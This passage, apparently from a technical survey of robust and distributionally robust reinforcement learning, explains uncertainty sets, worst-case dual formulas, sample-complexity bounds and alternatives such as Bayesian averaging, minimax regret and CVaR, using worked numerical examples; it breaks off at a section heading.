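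Wang and Si prove a general result of this kind for planners maximizing long-run average reward. They assume that the adversary chooses the dynamics once and that the planner may use its whole history. They define regret as the planner's total shortfall against the best average reward attainable under the true dynamics. A policy is then robust-optimal if its expected regret grows more slowly than time under every member of the set. Each member has a best average reward, attainable by a planner who knows the dynamics, and the robust value is the lowest of these. The proof uses neither rectangularity nor a Bellman equation.

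Whether such a policy exists depends on a condition called weak communication, which roughly means that the planner can always get back to the states that matter. Wang and Si construct an example without this condition in which every policy falls behind at a constant rate. A machine that can break permanently also violates the condition. Its operator could run it hard to measure the failure rate, but it might break before she learned anything useful.

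The long-run average also understates the losses from learning, because it gives no weight to losses over any finite period. Wang and Si show that a policy can be optimal by this standard and still do arbitrarily badly early on. Ordinary learning algorithms keep exploring, so their total shortfall keeps growing, typically with the square root of time. Wang and Si therefore propose a hybrid in which the planner starts each stage with the best policy for the worst-case model and runs a statistical test on what it observes. If the data contradict the model, the planner switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. This keeps the total shortfall against the robust average below a fixed bound over any horizon.

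For a courier who is learning about λ, being in North has a different value after fifty northern jobs than on the first day. A Bellman equation that assigns one value to each town cannot represent this difference. Most work on coupled sets therefore looks for special cases in which a little extra information is enough to restore the equation.

### Factors shared between states

One approach assumes that a few underlying factors drive all the transitions. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write each transition probability as

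$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i(s,a)\, w_i(s')$$

Each factor $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states. The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known and sum to one for each state and action. In a medical model, the factors might describe a fast and a slow form of a disease, and a 60-year-old on a certain treatment might follow the fast form with weight 0.3. The doctor knows the weights but not exactly how either form develops.

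Any uncertainty set can be written in terms of factors if there are enough of them, so Goyal and Grand-Clement also require the set to be r-rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses each factor independently of the others. In the disease example, the adversary can make the fast form worse without changing the slow form, but it has to use the same fast form for patients of every age.

If rewards do not depend on the next state, a planner can compute the optimal policy for such a set efficiently. This policy can be deterministic, and it is also an ordinary optimal policy for one member of the set. The method works because the adversary does the most harm by making each factor lead to next states of low value, whatever the current state, so the same choice of each factor is worst in every state.

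If rewards do depend on the next state, there may be no single distribution that is worst in every state. The courier's problem is r-rectangular with a single factor, the distribution of the next job. But she is paid for not having to move, so the worst distribution in North differs from the worst one in South. Grand-Clément proves that evaluating a fixed policy in problems of this type can be NP-hard even with one factor, because the rewards can encode the search for the largest group of people in a network who all know each other.

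One of the first applications was in health care. Joel Goh and colleagues used a factor model of how patients' health changes. According to Grand-Clément and colleagues, the study compared the worst-case costs of two existing screening guidelines for colorectal cancer. Evaluating given policies in this way is easier than searching for new ones.

Goyal and Grand-Clement concluded from two numerical examples that factor sets are less conservative than s-rectangular sets, because the robust policies for factor sets had better worst-case returns and also did better on the nominal model. The previous section complicates this conclusion by showing that an r-rectangular set is no milder than its smallest rectangular extension. If the s-rectangular sets had been those extensions, the two kinds of policy would have performed equally well. The improvement must therefore come from differences in the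 size or shape of the sets, not from the links between states. A factor model can still be useful, since describing the dynamics with a few factors may rule out many transition matrices that separate margins would allow.

### A limited number of bad months

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) keeps a separate uncertainty set for each state but lets the adversary depart from the nominal dynamics at most D times. With D = 0, this is an ordinary MDP, and with a large enough D, it is a rectangular robust MDP.

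The usual argument for the budget is a probability bound. If each state departs from its estimate independently with some small probability, the total number of departures is unlikely to be large. For 100 states with a 2% chance each, the bound guarantees with 99% probability that no more than eight depart, while an exact calculation gives six. This argument depends on independence. When one hidden cause moves many transitions together, either almost none of them depart or almost all of them do, so a limit of eight does not protect against a bad drug or a bad winter. Although a hidden cause and a budget are both reasons to reject rectangular sets, the usual argument for the budget fails when there is a hidden cause.

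The model has two versions. In the non-adaptive version, the adversary decides in advance which states will depart, and the planner does not find out when a departure happens. Mannor and colleagues prove that this version is NP-hard even when the possible dynamics in each state form a line segment, although it becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. In the adaptive version, the adversary decides as events unfold, the planner sees each departure after it happens, and the budget limits the number of steps at which the dynamics depart. For example, if an action leads to one of two states, an adaptive adversary with one departure left can wait to see which state the planner reaches rather than picking one in advance.

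The adaptive version is the tractable one, because the number of departures left, d, contains everything the planner needs to remember. Treating the pair (s, d) as the state gives

$$v(s,d) = \max_a \min\Big\{ \sum_{s'} \hat p(s')\big[r + \gamma v(s',d)\big],\;\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r + \gamma v(s',d-1)\big] \Big\}$$

where $\hat p$ is the nominal distribution and r is the reward. The adversary either keeps to the nominal model and saves its budget, or spends one departure. When d = 0, only the first option remains. The computing time is roughly that of a rectangular problem multiplied by D.

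The machine from the previous section shows how the budget affects a decision. Running it hard earns 1 a month, and the machine has a 0.9 chance of surviving a normal month. Running it gently earns 0.5 a month with no risk. Suppose a bad batch of oil lowers the chance of surviving a month of hard running to 0.87 for one month.

| Bad months left | Value of running hard this month | Value of running gently forever | Choice |
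|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 5.00 | Hard |
| 1 | 5.12 | 5.00 | Hard |
| 2 | 5.01 | 5.00 | Hard |
| 3 | 4.92 | 5.00 | Gentle |

If every month could be bad, running the machine hard would be worth only 4.61, so a rectangular planner would run it gently, for a value of 5.00. A planner who expects at most two bad months runs it hard, which raises the value only slightly, to 5.01 or 5.12. With three bad months left, she runs it gently forever, and the adversary never needs to use any of them.

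The budget may not make the operator any less cautious if a single bad month does enough damage. If bad oil lowered the survival probability to 0.8, running hard with just one bad month left would be worth 4.79. She would then run the machine gently forever, as the rectangular planner does.

To use this method, she also has to know when a bad month has occurred. Grand-Clément calls this requirement a significant departure from ordinary robust MDPs, where the planner sees only states and its own actions. Mannor and colleagues say it is reasonable when there is an external signal, such as a storm that a helicopter pilot can see, or when the unusual dynamics produce outcomes that almost never occur under the nominal ones. The machine operator has neither unless she can inspect the oil, because a machine that survives the month looks the same whether its chance of survival was 90% or 87%.

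### Counting what can still happen

In 2016, Mannor and colleagues generalised the budget to k-rectangular sets. The transition probabilities a planner has seen in the states visited so far can restrict what the probabilities in the remaining states can be. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, such observations can lead to at most k different sets of possible transition probabilities. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because observations in some states don't restrict the probabilities in others. A budget of D departures has k = D + 1, because the possibilities depend only on how many departures are left, from 0 to D.

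A planner can then solve the problem by tracking both the current state and which of the k sets still applies. This multiplies the number of states by at most k. The adversary may do anything consistent with what it has already revealed, so unlike a rectangular adversary, it cannot make the drug weak in one state and strong in the next.

Hidden causes fit this description if there are only a few of them. Suppose a winter is either mild or harsh, and the set of possible dynamics is rectangular once the type of winter is known. The planner's evidence may be consistent with only a mild winter, only a harsh one, or both, so k is at most 3. With ten types of winter, any non-empty combination might remain possible, so k could be as high as 1,023. The method also requires the planner to observe the transition probabilities, not just the resulting states. It covers only finite-horizon problems in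 which the planner visits each state at most once, and Grand-Clément sees no clear way to extend it to infinite horizons.

Other coupled sets need more general algorithms. Wang and Si's survey includes a policy-gradient method by Li and colleagues, which improves a policy in small steps. It can find the exact worst case of a given policy, but doing so takes considerable computation. Kumar and colleagues instead limit the size of the deviations across the whole problem. When they measure that size as the sum of absolute changes, they can compute a policy's worst case in polynomial time.

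## Learning a robust policy from data

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning estimates a nominal model of the dynamics from samples, builds an uncertainty set by taking a ball of similar dynamics around that model, and plans for the worst dynamics in the ball. The shape of the ball affects how much data the planner needs and can change which action it chooses.

### A ball around a simulator

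Chi and colleagues describe the procedure for a learner with a simulator that it can start in any state. The learner first estimates a nominal model from observed frequencies. For each state and action, it then allows every next-state distribution within distance σ of the nominal one. This set is sa-rectangular, so the learner can finish by running robust value iteration.

The car owner could have narrowed her range with more records. But the ball usually represents the difference between the simulator and the place where the policy will be used. If a robot's simulator uses the wrong friction, running it more times won't reveal the mistake. Samples from the simulator only locate the centre of the ball, so somebody has to choose the radius by judgement.

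The learner succeeds if its policy's worst-case return over the ball around the simulator's true dynamics is within ε of the best any policy can achieve. Its sample complexity is the number of samples it needs to succeed with high probability.

### Four distances

Four distances are common. Here $\hat p$ is the nominal next-state distribution for some state and action, and p is another candidate.

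| Distance | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \sum_{s'} \lvert p(s') - \hat p(s') \rvert$ |
| Chi-square | $\sum_{s'} (p(s') - \hat p(s'))^2 / \hat p(s')$ |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | $\sum_{s'} p(s') \log \big( p(s') / \hat p(s') \big)$ |
| Wasserstein | Least total of (probability moved × distance moved) needed to turn $\hat p$ into p |

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with nominal probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 9. Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. If the total variation radius is 0.2, the adversary moves 0.2 from the good state to the bad one. The probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, and the expected value falls to 7.

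The same shift has a chi-square distance of 0.44 and a KL distance of 0.154, so a radius of 0.2 allows it under KL but not under chi-square. Both distances also depend on the starting probabilities. If both outcomes had started at 0.5, moving 0.2 of probability would have given a chi-square distance of only 0.16. Wasserstein distance requires a measure of how far apart the states are. Moving 0.2 of probability to the bad state gives a distance of 0.2 if that state is one unit away and 2 if it is ten units away. Wasserstein distance therefore suits a robot that might end up a few centimetres from where the simulator puts it, but is unlikely to end up in another room.

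### Finding the worst case with one number

With thousands of states, the adversary has to choose thousands of probabilities for every action at every update. Duality replaces this with a search over a single number. For total variation, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the worst-case expected value as

$$\max_{\alpha} \Big\{ \sum_{s'} \hat p(s') \min\{v(s'), \alpha\} \;-\; \sigma \big(\alpha - \min_{s'} v(s')\big) \Big\}$$

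where α ranges from the lowest state value to the highest. In the example, the expression is 0.9α − 0.2α = 0.7α, which is largest at α = 10 and gives 7 again.

The best α is the value at which the adversary stops taking probability. The adversary takes probability from the highest-value states first and moves it all to the worst one. If the possible values are 10, 6 and 0, with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, an adversary that can move 0.2 in total takes 0.1 from the state with value 10 and 0.1 from the state with value 6. The best α is therefore 6, and the worst-case value is 4.2.

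For KL distance, the corresponding formula is

$$\max_{\lambda > 0} \Big\{ -\lambda \log \sum_{s'} \hat p(s')\, e^{-v(s')/\lambda} \;-\; \lambda \sigma \Big\}$$

When the maximum lies at a positive λ, the worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-v(s')/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With σ = 0.154, the best λ in the two-outcome example is about 7.4, and the value is again 7. The adversary raises the probability of every bad outcome in proportion to its nominal probability, rather than moving a fixed amount of probability to the worst state.

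The chi-square formula subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Unless the adversary ignores differences among the best states, the worst-case value is the nominal mean minus √(σ × nominal variance). Here that is 9 − √(0.44 × 9), or about 7.

### Outcomes that the nominal model rules out

Distributions in a KL ball can't give positive probability to a new successor, meaning a next state with probability zero under the nominal model, because multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. The same is true of a chi-square ball, because the chi-square definition would divide by zero. A total variation ball allows new successors only under some definitions. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, point out that earlier theory often defined total variation through the ratio of the two probabilities, which implicitly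 excludes new successors. They instead sum the absolute differences between the probabilities, which allows new successors. The dual formula above takes its minimum over all states, so it fits their definition. If new successors are excluded, the minimum should cover only the nominal successors.

This detail can reverse a decision, such as whether to run the machine from earlier sections hard or gently. The machine earns 1 a month when run hard, with a 0.9 chance of surviving, and 0.5 when run gently.

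| Uncertainty set | Gentle forever | Hard forever | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 5.00 | 5.26 | Hard |
| KL, radius 0.044 | 5.00 | 3.57 | Gentle |
| Total variation, radius 0.1, no new successors | 5.00 | 3.57 | Gentle |
| Total variation, radius 0.1, new successors allowed | 2.63 | 3.57 | Hard |

All three balls let the survival chance under hard running fall to 0.8, but they differ on the gentle action, which never breaks the machine in the nominal model. With a KL ball of any size, gentle running stays safe. With a total variation ball that allows new successors, gentle running can break the machine with probability 0.1 a month. Protecting the machine is then worth less because it may break anyway, so the operator goes back to running it hard.

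Lu and colleagues prove a result that explains this. If the worst state is worth zero, the total variation worst case equals 1 − σ times the worst case over another ball, whose distributions add no new successor states. The factor 1 − σ makes the robust operator behave partly like one with a lower discount factor. In the table, the discount factor for the gentle action falls from 0.9 to 0.81. A KL ball, by contrast, adds no discount to an action whose outcome is certain in the simulator. Whether robust planning favours a few safe states can therefore depend on whether the uncertainty set includes models in which those states are unsafe.

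### The price in samples

Before 2023, it was unclear whether a robust policy takes more data to learn than an ordinary one. For every distance that theorists had studied, the requirement for ordinary learning fell between the known lower and upper bounds for robust learning. Shi and colleagues closed the gap between the bounds for total variation and narrowed it for chi-square, assuming a simulator that the learner can query anywhere. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, and 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the data requirements are as follows.

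| Problem | Samples sufficient |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2}$ |
| Total variation ball | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2 \max\{1-\gamma, \sigma\}\, \varepsilon^2}$ |
| Chi-square ball | $\dfrac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2}$ |

The first two sample sizes are also necessary, so learning a policy that is robust to total-variation uncertainty is never harder than learning a standard one, and it is easier once σ exceeds 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the robust learner needs about a twentieth as many samples as the standard learner.

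The robust learner needs fewer samples because the adversary makes the values of states more alike. From any state, the adversary can send the planner to the worst state with probability σ. If g is the largest difference in value between two states, and one step's reward is at most 1, then g is at most 1 + (1 − σ)g, so it cannot exceed 1/σ. With σ = 0.2, that limit is 5, whereas in an ordinary MDP with this horizon the difference can be as high as 100. Using the same ε for both problems therefore makes the robust one look easier by comparison. If each learner had to come within the same fraction of its largest possible difference, the robust one would need about twenty times as many samples.

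For chi-square, learning a robust policy can take more samples than learning a policy for an ordinary MDP, even at a fixed ε. When σ is about 1, the lower and upper bounds match, and the learner needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples, or a hundred times as many in this example. A chi-square adversary has most of its effect by making rare outcomes more likely. With σ = 1, it can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.01. A small error in the estimate of that probability then changes the worst-case probability by about fifty times as much. A total variation adversary adds the same amount to a rare outcome's probability whatever its nominal value, so it doesn't magnify the error.

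The learner doesn't have to store a model of the dynamics to get the benefit of a total variation ball. Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, learn action values directly from one long run of experience. Whenever the run reaches a state of high value, their algorithm may replace it in the calculation with a fixed bad one. In the 9-to-7 example, it would replace two in nine of the good outcomes. The main term in their sample bound is

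$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}\, \varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3 \max\{1-\gamma, \sigma\}}$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of time spent on the least-tried combination of state and action. If the learner tries some action only once in a thousand steps, $1/\mu_{\min}$ is at least 1,000, and if it never tries it, the bound gives no guarantee.

### Rare transitions and long-run averages

KL balls took longer to understand. Some early bounds included the factor $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is more than 10⁴³ when γ = 0.99. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, replace these with much smaller ones. For a radius σ below 1, their upper bound amounts to the ordinary requirement multiplied by

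$$1 + \min\Big\{ e^{\sigma/p_\wedge},\, \frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{p_\wedge} \Big\} + \frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $p_\wedge$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. If the radius is very small, robustness adds almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, $p_\wedge$ = 0.001 and σ = 0.154, the radius that turned 9 into 7, the multiplier is about 430. The previous best bound gives 100,000, and the new lower bound gives 18. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, but they suggest that robustness of this kind is costly, and that nobody yet knows exactly how costly.

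Once σ reaches log(1/$p_\wedge$), about 6.9 here, the adversary can make any possible transition certain, including the rarest, so the exact probabilities no longer matter. The learner only has to find out which transitions are possible, which takes about SA/$p_\wedge$ samples, whatever the value of ε. Wang and colleagues prove that this number of samples is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

For planners that maximise long-run average reward, the effective horizon is infinite and the discounted bounds say nothing useful. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, measure difficulty by the bias span instead. This is the largest difference that the starting state makes to total reward, after subtracting the long-run average from each step. Write $H_0$ for the span in the nominal problem and $H_\sigma$ for the span in the robust one. For total variation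 balls of radius σ, the number of samples needed is, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2} \times \begin{cases} \min\{H_0, H_\sigma\} & \text{if } \varepsilon \text{ is above about } \sigma H_0 \\ \min\{H_0, H_\sigma\} + \sigma H_\sigma^2 & \text{if } \varepsilon \text{ is below about } \sigma H_0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold is $\sigma H_0$ because the adversary can lower the best average reward by at most that much. A learner whose tolerance ε is above this threshold can plan for the nominal model and still be robust enough. If $H_0 = 10$, $H_\sigma = 50$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the threshold is 0.1. At ε = 0.2, the multiplier is 10, as in ordinary learning. At ε = 0.05, it is 35, of which 25 comes from robustness. The result assumes the process settles into the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. This excludes the machine, which can run forever if treated gently but stays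 broken once it has failed.

A robust policy that must also meet a safety requirement may need to remember the past. Suppose a delivery robot first passes either a customer who pays 1 or a charging point that supplies 1 unit of energy. Each has probability 0.5, but an adversary can shift this by up to 0.1 in either direction. The robot then chooses either a payment of 1 or a unit of energy, and it must collect at least 1 unit of energy on average. If it remembers what it passed, it can choose the other and always end up with one of each. If its choice can't depend on the past, it has to choose energy 60% of the time to guarantee enough, and its worst-case average payment is 0.8. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, use an example of this kind to show that memory may be needed even when the uncertainty set is rectangular, because payment and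 energy have different worst cases. Their algorithm tracks how much of the requirement remains, and needs about SAH⁵/ε² samples for episodes of H steps.

### States the learner never visits

Most of these bounds assume a simulator that can start in any state. An online learner can reach a state only by acting in the training environment. This restriction matters less in ordinary learning, because a state that the learner almost never reaches hardly affects its return, but in robust learning the adversary may send the planner to that state.

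Lu and colleagues show how bad this can be with a two-state example. The learner earns a reward of 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad state. Training starts in the good state and never leaves it, so the learner can't find out which of two actions in the bad state is more likely to lead back. With a total variation ball of radius 0.2 that allows new successors, in the worst case the learner falls into the bad state on the first move with probability 0.2. If the better action has a nominal probability of 0.9 of returning the learner to the good state and the other has 0.3, choosing between them by coin toss lowers the expected reward by 0.06 per three-step episode. No amount of training reduces this loss. With a simulator that can start in the bad state, a modest number of trials would show which action is better.

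Two responses are to rule the problem out by assumption or to measure it. Lu and colleagues rule it out by assuming that some state has a worst-case return of zero, such as the state of a robot that has fallen and cannot get up. The adversary then does the most damage by sending the planner there, where it has nothing to learn because no action helps. Their algorithm needs about min{H, 1/σ} × H²SA/ε² samples, which is no worse than ordinary online learning. Adding an unreachable state of this kind doesn't change the problem in an ordinary MDP, but in a robust MDP where the adversary can introduce new successors, it gives the adversary somewhere worse to send the planner.

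He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, measure the difficulty of learning by the supremal visitation ratio, which roughly compares how often the planner may visit a state under shifted dynamics with how often it visits that state in training. They prove that any algorithm's total shortfall must grow with this ratio, that learning can become exponentially hard if the ratio is unbounded, and that no algorithm's shortfall can scale better with the ratio than their own algorithm's does. They also report that, in a simulated problem, learned policies got worse as the ratio rose.

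Their theory covers total variation, chi-square and KL balls. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, claim instead that chi-square and KL balls avoid the problem because they handle rarely visited states more smoothly. For chi-square balls, they give a bound of about H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε² samples and say it needs no extra assumptions.

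These balls exclude the two-state example, where training has exactly zero chance of reaching the bad state, but the problem returns on a longer path. Suppose that in training each of 20 steps continues along a path with probability 1/4 and otherwise leads to a safe, high-reward state. At the end of the path are two buttons, only one of which leads to a prize. Training reaches the buttons about once in a trillion episodes, but a chi-square ball of radius 3, or a KL ball of radius 1.39, lets the adversary make every step continue, so in the worst case the planner always has to choose a button. Ghosh and colleagues' chi-square bound grows only polynomially with the length of the path, while the number of episodes needed to reach the buttons quadruples with each extra step. The two are hard to reconcile unless the bound depends on a condition that excludes such paths. Their KL bound avoids this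 difficulty because it contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, but that factor also makes the guarantee weak for long episodes.

The radius matters a great deal here. With a chi-square radius of 1, the adversary reaches the buttons in only about one episode in 2,000, so the planner's choice of button makes little difference.

The online algorithms add a bonus to the estimated value of actions that have been tried only a few times, which encourages the learner to try them. They still assume the worst about the shift between training and use. A learner that was also pessimistic about rarely tried actions might not explore at all.

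### Training against an opponent

The methods so far keep a separate value for every state, which is impossible for a robot that relies on a camera. Adversarial training replaces the calculated worst case with a learned one. Two neural networks are trained in turns. One controls the robot, and the other learns to make it fail by applying disturbances, such as pushes of limited strength. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots this way in 2017, and Lu and colleagues cite their work as an example of the empirical success of robust methods.

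The opponent also supplies data that ordinary online training lacks. In the two-state example, an opponent allowed to intervene with probability 0.2 would put the learner in the bad state in about two of every ten episodes, where the learner could find out which action works. Training this way requires an environment that someone can disturb at will, so it is closer to having a full simulator than to learning in a fixed environment.

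The result is less certain than a solution of the robust Bellman equation, because the second network may have missed the most harmful disturbance. The robot's return against that network is then higher than its true worst-case return. Training the two in turns can also fail to converge. Suppose an opponent decides which of the machine operator's two lubricants is perfect and which is bad. If the first is bad, she learns to use the second. The opponent then swaps them, and she learns to use the first. If each side always makes its best reply to the other's last move, this continues forever. She never finds the safer policy of tossing a coin each month to choose the lubricant, because it is never the best reply to an opponent who has just committed to one arrangement.

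## The case for averaging, regret or a milder pessimism

Critics of pure worst-case planning object that it judges each plan only by the model under which that plan does worst. Suppose a planner thinks three sets of dynamics are possible and must choose between two plans.

| Plan | Return under model 1 | Return under model 2 | Return under model 3 | Worst case | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
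| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A worst-case planner picks B, and would still pick B if A returned 1,000 under each of the first two models. A planner who maximises the average return or minimises the largest regret picks A. The critics think A is the sensible choice unless the planner has a particular reason to expect model 3.

### What each rule assumes

A planner who averages solves

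$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{P} w(P)\, R(\pi, P)$$

where w(P) is the probability she gives to model P. The table uses equal weights, but the choice doesn't depend on them very much. Plan A has the higher average as long as model 3 has a probability below two thirds.

Regret is the gap between what a plan returns and what the best plan for the true model would have returned. The minimax-regret rule is

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{P} \Big[ \max_{\pi'} R(\pi', P) - R(\pi, P) \Big]$$

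Under models 1 and 2, plan B falls 6 short of plan A. Under model 3, plan A falls 3 short of plan B. The rule needs no probabilities, but it assumes that a shortfall of 3 matters equally under every model. If the planner may randomise, she can get a lower worst-case expected regret than either plan gives by choosing A with probability 2/3 and B otherwise, which limits it to 2.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces equal weighting to Pierre-Simon Laplace, the worst-case rule to Abraham Wald, and minimax regret to Leonard Savage.

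### Paying to find out

Averaging has a further advantage when the planner can learn as she goes. In Bayes-adaptive planning, she starts with a prior over models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard construction, which adds the history h to the state. With finitely many models, the probability of the next state is

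$$\Pr(s' \mid s, h, a) = \sum_{P} \Pr(P \mid h)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

This is an ordinary MDP with a much larger set of states. Because the state now includes what the planner knows, solving the MDP automatically accounts for the value of information.

For example, suppose a shopkeeper earns 0.5 a month from her current supplier's goods. A new supplier's goods would either sell every month, earning her 1 a month, or never sell, and a one-month trial would tell her which. She thinks the chance that they sell is 0.4, so she expects to earn less in the trial month than in an ordinary month. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying with the current supplier is worth 5. The trial is worth 10 if the goods sell and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if they don't, for an average of 6.7. She should run the trial whenever she thinks the chance of success is above 1/11, or about 9%.

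A worst-case planner who considers both outcomes possible values the trial at 4.5 and refuses it, however likely it is to succeed. Worst-case planners do value information when it improves their worst case. The courier kept records of her jobs because without them she lost money under every possible λ. But if the adversary can choose new dynamics at every step, the planner learns nothing about the future from past observations. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of chemotherapy, where a patient's present condition is evidence of how that patient responds to treatment. A planner who assumes that the response changes at every step can't use this evidence.

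The shopkeeper's trial is worthwhile only because she can go back. A permanent switch of suppliers would be worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, and she would refuse it. So an averaging planner has a reason to keep her options open, and it comes entirely from what she might learn. For the worst-case planner, being able to go back raises the trial's value from 0 to 4.5, which still isn't enough to justify it.

Averaging over models is different from planning for the average model. When one of the machine operator's two lubricants was perfect and the other bad, picking one at random and keeping it returned 6.79 on average, but a machine with the average survival chance would return only 5.26. The returns differ because a machine that has lasted a year probably has the good lubricant. Lobo and colleagues prove that a planner who maximises the average of the returns avoids the optimizer's curse, meaning that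 on average over the prior, her plan returns exactly what she predicted.

Planning with the history takes a lot of computation. Rigter and colleagues note that the number of reachable states grows exponentially when the state includes the history. Planning without the history is also hard. Lobo and colleagues point out that finding the best memoryless policy for an average over models is NP-hard. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Richard Dearden and colleagues with a shortcut that adds a bonus to each action's expected reward. The bonus estimates how much the planner's next decision would improve if she knew that action's true value. Because the shortcut looks only one step ahead, it can miss information that would be useful later.

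### Learning offline without a penalty

Offline reinforcement learning is a good place to test these ideas. The learner gets a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything before its policy goes into use. Most methods are conservative, meaning they penalise actions the data does not cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) removes the penalty and averages over models instead.

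One example uses two slot machines. The recorded data covers only the first, which pays out half the time. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, a conservative learner always plays the first machine. The averaging learner tries the second for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the conservative learner if the second machine is worse than the first, and much better if the second is better.

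For harder tasks, their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 neural-network models on the data and treats them as equally likely. It then trains a policy with memory on imagined runs, each using one model throughout. A run stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. Most earlier methods stop after a few steps and fill in the rest with a learned estimate of future value, which tends to be too high for unfamiliar actions. Longer runs reduce the weight of this estimate, which is 95% after 5 steps and 13% after 200 with a discount factor of 0.99. When Ni and colleagues made the runs stop earlier, the estimates became far too high and scores often fell to near zero.

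NEUBAY was compared with 21 earlier methods on 33 datasets of simulated robot control. The scores below are normalised averages, and higher is better. The last two rows compare NEUBAY with the best method that also learns a model.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
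| Adroit, handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Some conservative method had the highest average score in every group, but NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 individual datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 poor-quality datasets, 5 of the 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 medium-quality datasets that covered a narrow range of behaviour.

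Adding a penalty to NEUBAY itself is a cleaner comparison, because everything else stays the same. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, a small penalty made almost no difference to the average score (80.4 at best), and the largest one lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets, and on one for a one-legged hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the four mazes that NEUBAY could sometimes solve, every penalty cut its average score from 43.2 to 12 or less, so the large gap in the AntMaze row probably has a cause other than the penalty.

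These results show that a learner can often do without a penalty, but they don't test the main claim for worst-case planning, because the scores measure average return in one true environment per dataset. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by trying policies in the true environment, which a real offline learner couldn't do. This is common practice, and the methods they compared against do it too. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

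### Between the average and the worst case

A planner can also be less pessimistic by using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of cases. CVaR is the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. With equal weights on the three models, plan A averages 1 over its worst third, 4 over its worst half, and 7 overall. A planner who looks at the worst half is therefore indifferent between A and B, and one who looks at any larger share prefers A.

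CVaR is itself a worst case against an adversary who can multiply the probability of each case by at most 1/α, with the probabilities still summing to one. At α = 1/2, the adversary can raise the probability of model 3 from 1/3 to 2/3, where the averaging planner becomes indifferent.

The soft-robust criterion of Lobo and colleagues mixes the two:

$$(1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[R(\pi,P)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big[R(\pi,P)\big]$$

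If α is one third, plan A scores 7 − 6λ, so the planner prefers A when λ is below one half. This too is equivalent to an adversary who reweights the models, but now each model must also keep at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. (The term is not standard. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018) uses "soft-robust" for a plain average over the uncertainty set.)

Lobo and colleagues apply CVaR to the models and average over chance within each one, as a robust planner does. Rigter and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the total return, which makes the planner averse to bad luck as well as to bad models. Their example is an automated taxi that doesn't know today's traffic. It can learn which roads are busy but not when a pedestrian will step out. The adversary divides one budget between bad models and bad luck. With α = 0.05, it can make any course of events at most 20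 times as likely. If it makes heavy traffic 4 times as likely, it can make a particular run of red lights in that traffic at most 5 times as likely.

### Regret over training environments

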